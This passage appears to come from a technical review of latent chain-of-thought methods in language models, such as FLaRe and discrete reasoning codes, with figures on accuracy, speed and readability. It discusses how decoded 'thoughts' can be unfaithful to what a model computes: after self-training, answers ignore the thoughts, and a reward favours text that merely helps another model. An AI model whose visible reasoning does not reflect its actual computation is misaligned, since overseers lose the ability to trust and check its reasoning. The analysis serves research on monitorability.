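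FLaRe's 48.6% pass rate probably understates how often its thoughts contain a valid solution, because the test counts a correct solution by another route as a failure. A model with six pause tokens and no thoughts passed 3.8% of the time, and random numbers passed at most 0.3%, so the readings do come from the thoughts.

FLaRe's readout also explains its answers better. When the answer followed the twin, the decoded text showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI and PCCoT.

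Self-training has a more worrying effect. In this last stage, the model works on new questions that come with answers but no written solutions. The researchers decode its thoughts, keep those whose decoded solution ends in the right answer, and train on them. They also add a loss that rewards correct answers produced from the model's own thoughts. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points and the thoughts became slightly more readable, but the share of solvable pairs where the answer followed the twin fell from 91% to 76%. When the model was given thoughts from an unrelated question, its accuracy rose from 5.9% before this stage to 21.6% after it. The model had evidently learned to rely more on the question, which made its thoughts less faithful.

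The paper reports that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time, but that result uses two denoising steps, while the reading and twin tests used twenty. At twenty steps, FLaRe took 461 milliseconds per question, longer than the 267 milliseconds the ordinary model needed to write out its solution.

With a single step, the fastest setting, the decoded text can be badly misleading. The self-trained model answered 56.7% of questions correctly, but only 36.6% of its decoded solutions were right, so a reader would often have seen a wrong solution next to a correct answer. Five steps look like a better compromise. They took half the time of written reasoning, and 58.5% of answers and 60.8% of decoded solutions were correct.

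### Discrete codes in place of vectors

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace vectors with codes from a list of 10,000. To build the list, they turned written solutions into images, passed these through a document-reading encoder, and clustered the resulting vectors. The language model treats the codes as extra vocabulary. It reads the question, writes roughly six codes, and then answers in words.

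The carried state is therefore a token again, as in ordinary written reasoning. One code holds about 13 bits, so an average chain of 6.5 codes holds at most 86 bits. That leaves little room for hidden content, but it also limits the chain to the information five ordinary tokens can hold.

A separate decoder turns the codes into text without access to the question. While the language model learned to use the codes, the team blocked the decoder's training signal from reaching the model. This protects the model's accuracy but also prevents the signal from training the model to use codes that are easier to read.

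On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% with codes and 81.2% with written reasoning. On the harder problems of MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% with codes and 69.4% with written reasoning. Only the models with codes were trained with reinforcement learning, so these gaps probably understate how much accuracy the models lose by reasoning in codes instead of words. A 2-billion-parameter model did about as well on MATH-500 with codes (29.4%, even before reinforcement learning) as with written reasoning (29.2%).

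The decoded text often has correct arithmetic but garbles other details of the problem. In a problem about Eliza's overtime pay, the decoder produced text about "Ethan" and "extra comic pays". In another, a runner's 540 meters became 540 miles. When two people shared 90 slices of pizza, the text ended with "45 people at the party" instead of 45 slices each. Chang and colleagues call such errors inconsequential because the calculations and final answers are correct.

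These errors matter more when the decoded text is used to read the model's reasoning. Six codes can't hold the wording of a whole solution, so the decoder has to invent some of it, and the text doesn't show which parts. "45 people at the party" could be a decoding error, or the model could have misunderstood the question. A reader can catch "Ethan" by looking at the question, but can't check an intermediate number this way.

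The decoder also gets numbers wrong. In a problem about a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and bears more than two million lemons a year, the decoded text multiplied 90 by $1.50 and then by 12. The model's answer, one year, was correct, but it doesn't follow from anything in the text. Outside arithmetic, names and units often matter most, as in a payment record, where the reader needs to know whether the money went to Tom or to Sarah.

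The team also used the decoded text as a training signal during reinforcement learning. A separate frozen model received the question and the decoded text, and the reasoning model earned a reward if the frozen model answered correctly. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%. But the reward favors text that helps another model reach the right answer, and such text need not describe what the reasoning model did. The frozen model might also solve easy questions without the text.

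Some evidence suggests that the answers depend on the codes. When the team cut the model off after four codes, its average accuracy on four arithmetic tests fell by 12.4 points. The twin test would be more informative, and codes are well suited to it because an experimenter could swap one code and leave the others unchanged.

### Does committing to a step help?

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* gives a theoretical reason to expect discrete steps to help with exact computation. When a model writes a token, a small error in its final hidden state disappears unless it changes which token is chosen. If the model passes the hidden state on instead, the error carries over into the next step.

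The paper models the expected squared error after M steps as

E‖error‖² = (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) · d σ²

where d is the number of dimensions, σ is the size of the noise that each step adds, and L is the factor by which a step stretches existing differences. A lot depends on L. After six steps, the error is about ten times that of one step if L is 1.1, but only 1.3 times if L is 0.5.

A written step can absorb more noise when the model gives its top token a higher probability. If that probability is q, the token's score leads the next one by at least log(q / (1 − q)), which is 4.6 for q = 0.99 but only 0.4 for q = 0.6. High confidence is a drawback in problems that call for search, because a model that puts 0.99 on one branch has only 0.01 left for all the others. The paper concludes that words suit execution, while continuous states suit exploration.

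The paper supports this with Coconut's results, where written reasoning did better on GSM8K (42.9% against 34.1%) and continuous thoughts did better on ProsQA. A new experiment on GSM8K adds noise to both kinds of model. As the noise increased, the accuracy of written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's accuracy declined from the start.

The part of the argument about exploration is weak, because pause tokens do about as well as continuous thoughts on ProsQA. The paper also finds that adding noise to the thoughts hurts performance less on ProsQA than on GSM8K, and attributes this to the nature of exploratory tasks. A simpler explanation is that Coconut barely uses its thoughts on ProsQA. The paper also measures commitment through the language-model head, but a low top probability may mean only that the head decodes continuous thoughts poorly.

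The execution half has better support. Hwang and colleagues' sentence-predicting models were more accurate at mathematics when each step went through text. Similarly, 62.6% of the solutions decoded from the FLaRe model's thoughts were right, compared with 59.1% of its direct answers. Some of that difference may come from the decoder, which has about three times as many parameters as the model that answers.

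With GPT-2, however, CODI's continuous thoughts almost match written reasoning on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Much of Coconut's shortfall therefore seems to come from how it was trained, and "fundamental limits" is too strong a description.

### Does readability cost performance?

Readable designs seem to perform no worse than other latent methods. SONAR-LLM generates better text than the LCMs, SELR's explanation loss raised accuracy, and FLaRe beat Coconut and CODI on both accuracy and readability. CoCoMix also improved when it learned labeled concepts. A likely reason is that written steps specify what a model's intermediate states should contain, which an answer alone does not.

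All the latent methods tested on GSM8K are somewhat less accurate than written reasoning, but the loss comes from leaving out the words, not from adding a readout. In exchange, they are faster. FLaRe shows this tradeoff unusually clearly, because its decoded solutions were slightly more accurate than the written-reasoning model in the same comparison (62.6% against 59.3%) but took 959 milliseconds instead of 267. If every solution needs to be read, the model might as well write out its reasoning.

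A more precise code can make the model less accurate. When Ouali and colleagues enlarged FLaRe's code from 8 vectors to 32, the autoencoder reproduced 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but the model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. Each detail the code preserves is one more the model has to generate correctly. Across 66 autoencoders, the share of solutions reproduced exactly had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the decoded solutions (−0.12).

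Corrupting the solutions and codes during training lowered exact reproduction from 99.8% to 96.8% but raised accuracy from 43.8% to 47.1%, because a slightly wrong code still decoded to the same solution. As with the noise-trained SONAR decoder, the drawback for a reader is that different vectors produce identical text.

Prose is also harder to preserve than equations. Eight vectors reproduced about 99% of solutions written as bare equations but only 44% of those written in sentences, and training on the sentences lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 points. FLaRe can produce a solution in prose, but its decoder then also receives the question as input, so names and units in that text can be right even though the thought doesn't contain them.

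The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness is stronger. Self-training made FLaRe more accurate but its answers less dependent on its thoughts. On ProsQA, the training changes that Cui and colleagues made to Coconut made the model depend on its thoughts but lowered its accuracy by about 4 points. Two cases aren't enough to establish a rule, but they fit a simple explanation. If a model can get the answer from the question, a loss that rewards only correct answers doesn't train it to go through the steps that a reader sees.
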